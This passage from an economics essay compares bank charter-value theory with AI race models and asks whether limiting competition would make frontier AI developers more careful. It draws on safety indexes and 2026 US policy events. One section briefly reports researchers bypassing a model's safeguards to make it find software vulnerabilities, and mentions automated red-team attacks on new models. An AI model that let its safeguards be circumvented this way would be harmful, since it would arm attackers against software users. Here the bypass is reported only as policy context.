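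The case for a ceiling depends on how fast a gambling bank can grow. In the example, a bank with just over $4 of capital gambles most profitably by paying about 6.2 percent and growing to more than eight times its original size within a year. If supervisors stopped any bank from more than doubling in size, about $3.30 of capital would be enough without a ceiling.

Limits on entry raise every bank's margin but still leave each bank free to outbid its rivals for deposits. Hellmann and colleagues therefore find that entry limits can't produce an efficient outcome either.

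### Who pays for capital?

Capital has advantages that this model leaves out. It covers losses from bad luck as well as from gambling. Supervisors can also find it in a bank's accounts, whereas they have to estimate charter value.

Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013), in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, also deny that capital is expensive for society. In a comment to US regulators, Admati (2024) argued that banks gain from borrowing partly because the tax system favours debt and because others bear some of the costs and risks. If lost subsidies account for 3 of the 4 cents that a dollar of capital costs the example bank, society loses only 1 cent. But the owners still lose all 4 cents, so requiring more capital could still reduce the bank's charter value even if it costs society little.

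Repullo answers that concern by arguing that banks pass the cost of capital on to depositors. In his model, banks are spaced around a circular road and compete with their nearest neighbours for depositors, who dislike travelling. If holding $4 of capital per $100 of deposits costs a bank 16 cents a year, competition lowers the deposit rate from 5.70 to 5.54 percent and leaves the bank's margin and charter value unchanged. The capital requirement then affects the owners' choice of risk only by increasing their stake in the bank, so a high enough requirement always makes a prudent outcome possible. Under Hellmann and colleagues' formula for deposit rates, depositors also bear almost all of the cost, 95 percent at an elasticity of 19.

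Capital requirements can therefore cost depositors money too, although 16 cents on $100 is much less than the $13 or so a year that a gambling bank would cost the insurer on average. The depositors in Repullo's model have nowhere else to put their money. If they could move it to money market funds, as US savers did around 1980, banks would have to bear more of the cost or charge borrowers more.

Repullo finds that if the gamble's winnings are large enough, both capital requirements and deposit-rate ceilings may keep banks prudent only if deposit rates fall below zero. Requiring capital only for the risky asset avoids this, and costs depositors nothing as long as banks are prudent. But supervisors would then have to know which asset a bank holds, which the model assumes they can't observe. Repullo suggests that banks might reveal this if regulators offered lower requirements to those that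 use their own risk estimates, but does not work out whether they would report honestly.

Banks can also manipulate their reported capital. In their 1999 paper, Hellmann and colleagues describe how a bank can raise it without becoming any richer, by selling assets that have gained value and keeping those that have lost value on its books at their old prices.

A sudden increase in capital requirements can also hurt borrowers. If a bank with $6 million of capital and $100 million of assets had to double its capital ratio to 12 percent at once and could not raise new capital, it would have to shrink to $50 million of assets. Hellmann and colleagues therefore suggest phasing in higher requirements, perhaps with a temporary ban on dividends so that profits build up capital.

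### Combining competition with limits on borrowing

*Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry* (Corbae and Levine, 2019), a preliminary paper, simulates these policies in a model fitted to US data. The model starts with three equal banks, whose managers care less about the future than their shareholders do. With five banks, total lending is 30 percent higher, but banks take 13 percent more risk.

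They then limited each of the three banks to $5 of deposits per dollar of the owners' money, down from about $15. Risk fell by 18 percent. Safer banks were worth more to their owners, so the number of banks eventually rose by 88 percent. Risk did not rise again, because in this model the number of banks no longer affects how much risk banks take once the limit binds.

Corbae and Levine conclude that policymakers can have the benefits of competition without making banks more fragile. But the limit also cut lending by 37 percent. They estimate that a planner who could set lending and risk directly would have cut lending by 24 percent and risk by 9 percent, so the limit is too strict.

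Making managers as patient as shareholders reduced risk by only 3 percent. Corbae and Levine also argue that limits on borrowing reduce risk more when managers are patient, and report a difference of 2.8 percentage points. However, the risk levels they give imply almost the same reduction in both cases, 18.3 percent with short-sighted managers and 18.7 percent with patient ones.

In their US data for 1987 to 1995, borrowing and risk were more closely linked at banks where large institutions held more of the shares. They interpret this as a sign that strong owners make capital rules more effective, but do not claim to have shown causation. Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, give a reason to doubt this interpretation. According to VoxEU's *Bank governance and regulation*, they found that stricter capital rules were associated with more risk at banks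 with a powerful owner and less risk at widely held banks. They suggest that powerful owners take more risk to make up for what they lose under the rules.

Broader evidence is more favourable to capital rules. *Financial liberalization and bank risk taking*, a study of 4,333 banks in 83 countries, found that liberalisation led banks to take more risk. In developed countries, it did so by increasing competition. Capital requirements reduced the harm in both developed and developing countries.

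### Rules that protect banks and rules that burden them

Restricting banks does not necessarily make their charters more valuable. *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives* (González, 2005) studied 251 listed banks in 36 countries from 1995 to 1999. Banks in countries with tighter restrictions had a lower Tobin's q (by about 0.15), more bad loans and more volatile share prices.

González found that among banks with the same charter value, those under tighter restrictions took less risk, presumably because they had fewer opportunities to do so. But more restricted banks also tended to have lower charter values, which gave them less reason to be careful, and overall they were riskier.

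Governments may also tighten restrictions because their banks are in trouble. González tried to allow for this by predicting each country's restrictions from its latitude, religions and legal tradition. The main results held, but these traits could affect banks in other ways.

The study does not show that limits on entry reduce charter value, because its index of restrictions combines barriers to new banks with government control of credit and limits on selling insurance or investing in securities. Barriers to entry protect existing banks, while the other rules mostly burden them. Suppose a limit on entry earns the example bank $1 million a year, but the government also makes it lend cheaply to favoured industries, which costs it $600,000 a year. Its charter is then worth $4 million instead of $10 million, even though entry is just as limited.

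Relaxing bank rules can increase risk even if it raises profits. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) studied 91 US bank holding companies around a 2018 law that relaxed some rules. The large banks that benefited became more profitable and had lower compliance costs, but they took more risk. Higher profits may have given them more to lose, but the law also removed rules that had restrained them.

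### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Who pays | What owners lose if the bank fails | How the tool can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on entry | Depositors and borrowers, through worse rates and less lending | Future profits | Competitors outside banking take the profits, or managers waste them |
| Ceilings on deposit rates | Depositors, if the ceiling binds | Future profits | Savers leave, or banks spend the profits on gifts and branches |
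| Capital requirements | Owners, depositors or borrowers, depending on competition | Money they have already put in | Accounts hide losses, or owners choose riskier assets |
| Prompt closure | Owners of failing banks, and the insurer if losses exceed capital | Their charter and their chance of recovery | Supervisors notice too late, lack money or hesitate |

Limits on entry also keep out new banks that would have lent to local businesses, as in the nineteenth-century towns. Capital requirements are usually the better choice, since they put the owners' money at risk without keeping out more efficient rivals. A ceiling on deposit rates, set above the normal market rate, could still help where insured banks can grow very quickly by outbidding others for deposits.

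None of these tools works well unless supervisors close failing banks. In Corbae and Levine's model, an 80 percent chance of a rescue that let owners keep 72 percent of the bank's value raised risk by 6 percent, and by 14 percent once the prospect of rescue had attracted new banks.

Supervisors can also close a bank before its capital runs out. If they close the example bank when its capital has fallen from $6 million to $2 million, the remaining $2 million can cover losses that come to light later, and the owners receive whatever is left. The owners still lose the charter, so they have a reason to be careful even if the insurer pays nothing. But supervisors might close a bank that would have recovered, as many thrifts recovered when interest rates fell in 1983.

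## Would protected profits make AI developers more careful?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Like insured banks, these frontier AI developers collect the gains from taking risks, while other people could bear much of the loss. If the charter value hypothesis held for them, a government could make them more careful by limiting competition to protect their profits.

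The nearest published argument comes from Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. In an interview (UChicago Harris, 2026), she suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have room to work on both safety and new capabilities. Her argument concerns the resources developers would have. The idea that they would take fewer risks for fear of losing their profits is an inference from the banking model. It requires that developers earn rents, expect to keep them for years if they don't gamble, and would lose them in an accident.

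### Do developers have profits to lose?

AI developers do have revenue. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic took in about $17 billion. Together, that is an annual rate of $108 billion, although the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

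Profits are harder to find. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the previous one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to an accounting rule that made the company revalue notes as its shares rose. He considers Anthropic profitable, with a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Even that cash flow is not necessarily a rent, because investors also need a normal return on their money.

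Charter value depends on future profits, however, and investors expect OpenAI and Anthropic to make large ones, so the companies' owners have a lot to lose. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares.

The example bank could keep its rent of $1 a year by carrying on as before, but an AI developer probably can't. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the AI market as highly concentrated because entry is expensive. Yet the leading developers compete hard, and OpenAI's recent growth came partly from aggressive price cuts.

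Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also catch up quickly. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these models was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

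If the example bank's rent ended three months after it stopped improving its service, its charter would be worth about 25 cents instead of $10. This example exaggerates the problem for AI developers, because customers don't all leave as soon as a cheaper model matches the one they use. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that market leaders can train future models on data from their existing users. Still, much of a developer's expected profit comes from models it hasn't built yet.

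*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a developer that stops growing will probably have to close or sell itself to owners who want faster growth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, almost twelve times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The company must grow considerably to pay for them.

### How far ahead do they look?

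The example bank needed a rent of at least $0.50 a year to stay prudent when its owners valued next year's dollar at 90 cents. If they value it at only 70 cents, a rent of $1 a year is worth $3.33 in total, less than the $5 needed to prevent gambling. The bank would then need at least $1.50 a year, three times as much.

A discount factor of 0.7 means that owners want a return of about 43 percent a year. Even patient owners will behave this way if they expect to lose their profits to a rival. Suppose they value next year's dollar at 90 cents, but each year have a 22 percent chance of losing the business however careful they are. Their effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7.

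Ownership can make a company's leaders less impatient. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control of the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, so they need not behave like managers who will leave before a gamble goes wrong. Their control does not reduce the risk from rivals, but protection from competition could, which is the best reason to think that the bank mechanism might work for AI.

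### Would an accident cost them those profits?

A bank that gambles and loses can't repay its depositors, so its supervisor finds out and closes it. An AI developer could cut corners and cause harm that nobody traces to it, or pay a fine and carry on. The threat of losing future profits weakens if the company expects to keep its business after an accident, as it does for banks when supervisors let insolvent ones stay open.

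Customers may push AI developers to reduce ordinary errors, and competition can increase that pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI model. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, presumably because a more reliable product wins customers from rivals. Fewer competitors could therefore mean less safety. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors that developers can reduce with, for example, more data, and excludes catastrophes.

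Future profits do little to deter owners from risking rare disasters. If the example bank's gamble failed only once in a hundred years and still paid an extra $5 in the other years, the charter would have to be worth $495 to deter the gamble, compared with $5 at even odds. By the same formula, the owners of a developer worth $1.25 trillion would accept a 1 percent chance of losing everything if success brought them more than about $12.6 billion, which is slightly more than OpenAI's revenue in one quarter.

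Owners also ignore harm beyond the value of their company. Suppose this developer has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage to other people. A safeguard that removed the risk would save the owners an average of $12.5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. If it cost $30 billion, its benefits to society would far exceed its cost, but the owners would not pay for it. Even if protection from competition doubled the company's value, the safeguard would save them only $25 billion.

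*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes to reduce this gap by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would demand minimum safeguards. As evidence that developers do too little now, it cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey shows that this opinion is common, but doesn't measure how much developers should spend on safety. An insurer would also have to be able to pay for the largest disasters. Otherwise, it would have the same reason as the developer to ignore part of the loss.

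A catastrophe at one AI developer could end every other developer's profits, either through physical destruction or because governments banned the technology. In the banking model, by contrast, a careful bank keeps its charter when a reckless rival fails.

Suppose the example bank has a rival that gambles every year, and each gamble has a 50% chance of putting both banks out of business. The bank's effective discount factor falls to 0.45, so a rent of $1 a year is worth only $1.82. The bank would need $2.75 a year to stay prudent. Dziuda describes the same reasoning among AI developers, who think a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they join the race, so they may as well join and hope to win.

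### When the profits are also the prize

A bank that wins its gamble normally gets a one-off payment, but an AI developer that takes a risk to finish a model sooner may also gain customers, revenue for the next model and a lead in using AI to improve AI (often called recursive self-improvement). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement in its prospectus as the core of its plan, and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals.

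An earlier variant of the bank example showed that a win that doubled the charter's value would make a prudent bank gamble. A smaller prize is enough. Let W be the value of the charter after a win. With a rent of $1 and a discount factor of 0.9, prudence is worth $10, so the bank stays prudent only if

10 ≥ ½(6 + 0.9W),

which means that W can be at most about $15.60. The table compares this case with the others. Gambling here means gambling once and then returning to prudence.

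| Change to the example bank | Value of prudence | Value of gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $7.50 | Prudent |
| Discount factor of 0.7 | $3.33 | $4.17 | Gamble |
| Rival that may ruin both banks | $1.82 | $3.41 | Gamble |
| Win raises charter value to $15.60 | $10.00 | About $10.00 | Indifferent |
| Win raises charter value to $20 | $10.00 | $12.00 | Gamble |

Even very patient owners will gamble if the prize is large enough. If the odds are even and winning would at least double the value of the bank's charter, they prefer to gamble however patient they are, because patience makes them care more about the larger future profits as well as the ones they might lose. If the gamble succeeds 99 times in 100, a gain of about 1 percent in the charter's value is enough to make them prefer it.

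Protecting the winner's profits can therefore have the opposite effect to protecting a bank's charter. If the leading developer were guaranteed ten years without competition, it would have more to lose, but every developer would also have more reason to become the leader.

### What models of AI races say about the number of developers

The formal literature on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016). In its model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does. Armstrong and colleagues call e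 "enmity". If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

If a team reduces its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams have a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams have an 80 percent chance. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it gives up less by making a win more dangerous.

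The risk depends as much on what losers receive as on the number of teams. If e is 0.5 instead of 1, the risk falls from 50 percent to zero with two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent with five. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), developers make such a change by promising to donate part of any enormous profits. If every developer valued the chosen causes as highly as its own victory, donating half the prize would have the same effect as halving e. The clause makes developers safer by reducing what the winner keeps, but they must trust the winner to pay.

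More developers can also be dangerous because, as *To regulate or not* (2019) finds, a larger group is more likely to include one that ignores safety and wins the race. If each developer independently had a 10 percent chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Developers share a fixed pool of resources, which they spend on speed or safety. When there are more developers, they spend more of the pool on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. When the number of developers exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

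Giving each developer more resources always speeds up progress, but it makes AGI safer when there are few developers and more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda's suggestion is based on this result. The result gives some support to having fewer, better-funded developers, but the money helps because it pays for safety, and a government could provide it without protecting developers' profits.

The economist Li Gan (not the author of the Texas thrift study) presents a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI models more capable. Each has an ordinary business, which it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and also competes for an additional prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives early. A catastrophe at any developer destroys everything for all of them.

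Delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. With N developers, each accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the industry's total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows with N because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from. If the developers jointly set one pace for everyone, they would accept the delay whenever it lowered the hazard by at least r.

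| Developers | Reduction in hazard needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The probabilities depend on chosen inputs and are not forecasts. Li Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The comparisons between rows are more informative than the probabilities themselves, but they also depend on these choices. With a starting risk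 of 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent.

The developers in this model are very patient, with a discount rate of about 3 percent a year, but they still race, so a longer horizon alone would not restrain them. If arriving early did not help win the prize, three developers would use only 0.33 percent of their computing power on capability, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent.

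### When fewer developers do not help

Limiting the field to two developers may not stop them from racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fraction of the firms' top speed, and if either firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This is close to the charter value mechanism, since the firms' only reason to slow down is to protect those profits.

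A firm's own progress at top speed makes its profit grow at a rate α, while its rival's progress reduces it at a rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β). When the yearly risk of disaster is a constant λ, the discounted value of racing, per dollar of current profit, is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), where r is now the yearly discount rate. The value of pacing is 1/(r − g(α − β)). Racing is therefore worth more to both firms if

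λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose α is 15 percent a year, β is 5 percent and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The firms will then race if the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 7.5 percent, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 7.5 percent, which is (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms would therefore race at a risk of 4 percent a year, even though that adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years.

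If the risk is constant, patience doesn't change these thresholds, because racing increases future profits as well as endangering them. Patience does favour pacing if the danger grows as the firms move further ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing can be harder to sustain when firms keep new models secret for longer, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Hiding their progress could therefore make two developers more dangerous, even with the same profits at stake.

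In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing the number of teams can even increase the risk. This happens when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner. With e at 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Two teams | Five teams |
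|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

Adding teams reduces the risk only in the second row, where the risk is already low. This exception is therefore a poor argument for encouraging new developers to join a dangerous race.

How the number of developers affects their behaviour also depends on whether each new developer adds to the industry's total hazard. In the main version of Li Gan's model, the total hazard at any given pace is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds hazard, individual developers may slow down when others join, because the prize makes up a smaller part of the industry's value. Total risk still rises in all of Li Gan's calculations for one to five developers, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

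A single developer would have no one to race. In Li Gan's formula, its hurdle for delay would fall to r, the same as under the common rule. But it would still count only its own losses, and it would face a race again if a foreign competitor appeared. A common rule achieves the same pace without giving one developer a monopoly. Antitrust law may be an obstacle, however. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that developers fear investigations if they work together on safety.

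In one case of Li Gan's model, sharing more research with competitors, the opposite of protecting a developer's lead, removes the race. If every developer immediately published its capability research, none could get ahead, and all would choose the coordinated pace. In practice, developers would keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

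### Protecting the stake without raising the prize

Doubling the value of both the ordinary business and the prize changes nothing in Li Gan's model. Each developer has twice as much to lose from a catastrophe, but also twice as much to gain by arriving first. What matters is the size of the prize relative to the business that each developer keeps if it comes second. With three developers and everything else unchanged, the probabilities of catastrophe are:

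| Prize compared with one developer's ordinary business | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The same size | 49% |
| Three times as large | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 81% |

In the AI models, the clearest counterpart to charter value is profit that a developer can keep without winning the race. Such profit makes the developer more careful, while profit that goes to the winner makes it less careful. Behaviour in a simplified race experiment fits this pattern. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which let them catch up. Position was not the only influence, since participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. They also had much less at stake than the owners of a trillion-dollar company.

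A limit on entry affects both kinds of profit. It keeps out competitors that would take customers from every existing developer, which makes second place more profitable. It also protects the profits of whichever developer eventually wins. Whether the limit makes developers more careful depends on which effect is larger, and this can't be determined by counting developers. Most of the protected profit may come from ordinary business if customers use several suppliers, but most of it goes to the winner if they all move to the best model as soon as it appears.

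## Would limiting entry entrench reckless AI developers?

A limit on entry would protect every developer already in the market, including careless ones. It would do less harm if the developers with the strongest positions were also the most careful.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded the developers in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

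| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

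The companies with the most capable models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took the top three places. If grades were unrelated to capability, the chance of this would be 1 in 84. But profits from other businesses do not explain the ranking. In the race models, a developer is more careful when it has profits it would keep even if another company won the AI race. Google and Meta earn large profits of this kind from advertising, yet both ranked below Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on AI for their income.

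The grades partly measure openness, so a developer that worked carefully in private could get a poor grade. The institute relied on public documents and a survey, and it could not independently check what companies told it. Answering the survey was one of the 37 indicators, and the five companies that answered it took the top five places.

None of the indicators measures how much of its budget a developer spends on safety, and the companies' announcements give only partial information. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched that model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to run automated attacks against its new models' safeguards. At a rental price of $2 an hour,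 that would cost about $1.4 million, or less than 0.02 percent of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. The figure leaves out staff and other tests, but a much smaller developer could have afforded this part of the work.

### Have the leaders kept their promises?

According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is an argument for limiting competition, since a developer that will pause only if its rivals do may find it easier to pause when it has fewer of them.

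But the rivals include foreign companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. A US limit on entry would not meet that condition.

The leading companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they test models and handle dangerous ones, also leave executives a lot of freedom. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while its revenue was growing quickly. The fall may partly reflect two new indicators, on military use and on companies' responses to serious incidents.

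The effect of an entry limit would also have depended on when it was imposed. The three companies with failing grades (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) were all founded in 2023, so a worldwide limit imposed in 2022 would have kept them out. A limit imposed in 2020 would also have kept out Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and now has the highest grade. A limit imposed today would protect both Anthropic and xAI from new competitors.

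Nine companies are too few to show why some do better than others. The three leaders differ from most of the rest in age, customers and public attention, as well as in capability, and any of these differences could explain their grades. No frontier developer has yet had its profits protected by law, so there is no record of how such a company would behave.

### How likely must revocation be?

Protected profits deter a developer from gambling only if it would lose them. Let q be the probability that a bank loses its charter after a failure. In the bank example with a yearly profit of $1, gambling brings in an extra $2 on average. It fails half the time, and the owners then lose $9 of future profits if the charter ends. The bank stays prudent only if

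q × ½ × $9 ≥ $2, or q ≥ 0.44.

For an AI developer to lose its licence, someone would have to trace the harm to the company, the regulator would have to revoke the licence, and the courts would have to uphold the decision. If each step had a 75 percent chance of success, q would be 0.42, which is too low for the threat to deter the company.

If protection from competition doubled the bank's profit to $2 a year, gambling would bring in an extra $1.50 and failure would put $18 at risk, so a q of only 0.17 would be enough to deter gambling. But protection may also make the government less willing to revoke a licence, because it would have fewer other suppliers to turn to. If q fell from 0.6 to 0.1 as the profit doubled, the bank would switch from prudence to gambling.

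Regulators kept insolvent thrifts open partly because they lacked the money to close them. The main harm from closing an AI developer would be the loss of a service that the government and much of the economy had come to rely on. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The more the agencies use these models, the harder it will be to do without one of the suppliers.

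The government has already shown that it can drop one AI supplier more easily when it has another. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the department acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, not an accident, but the department would have had less bargaining power with only one possible supplier.

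### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Events in June 2026 came closer to a test of revocation. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models to cover, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence.

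A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's view that the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

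The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

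The government therefore showed it would act quickly against a leading developer. But it did not threaten Anthropic's whole business. The company's other models stayed on sale, and the export controls did not by themselves require US agencies to stop using the two models.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Losing 19 days of profit would cost the example bank about 5 cents. If the only penalty for failure were a suspension, it would have to last more than five and a half years to keep the bank prudent.

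If an AI developer has rivals, a short suspension may hurt it more than it would hurt a bank, because customers can move to another model and stay there. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. Those models weakened the security case for withdrawing Fable 5, since an attacker could use them instead, but they also gave customers an alternative. With fewer developers, a withdrawal would remove more of the danger but also harm the public more, so the government might hesitate longer.

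Revocation must also spare careful developers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the *AI Safety Index*. That doesn't prove Fable 5 was safe, but it does make Anthropic an odd choice for the first developer to punish.

Revoking charters arbitrarily can remove the deterrent, just as revoking them too leniently can. Suppose the example bank always loses its charter if it fails, but may also lose it in any year for reasons unrelated to its conduct. If the chance of that is above about 11 percent a year, the charter is worth too little to keep the bank prudent.

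### Does the new system limit entry?

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still asking which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

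Conner had argued in the think tank's earlier article that the government's actions together amounted to licensing. Companies may call their cooperation voluntary, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's case only partly supports this. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. Still, OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer.

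Even if this is licensing, it controls the release of individual models, not how many companies may train them, so it doesn't create protected profits like those from a scarce bank charter. It may even reduce profits. If the best closed model is three months ahead of the best open one, an extra 30-day delay shortens that lead by a third. The delay would be shorter if the government tested the model while the developer was still running its own tests.

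Foreign developers would not have to wait, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals. Restrictions with that effect look more like a rule that burdens existing banks than one that keeps new banks out.

Anthropic has offered to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide computing power for government tests. Such help could later become a barrier to entry. A start-up would struggle to match it, and if officials came to expect it, they might find it easier to approve models from companies they already knew.

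### The case for a licence

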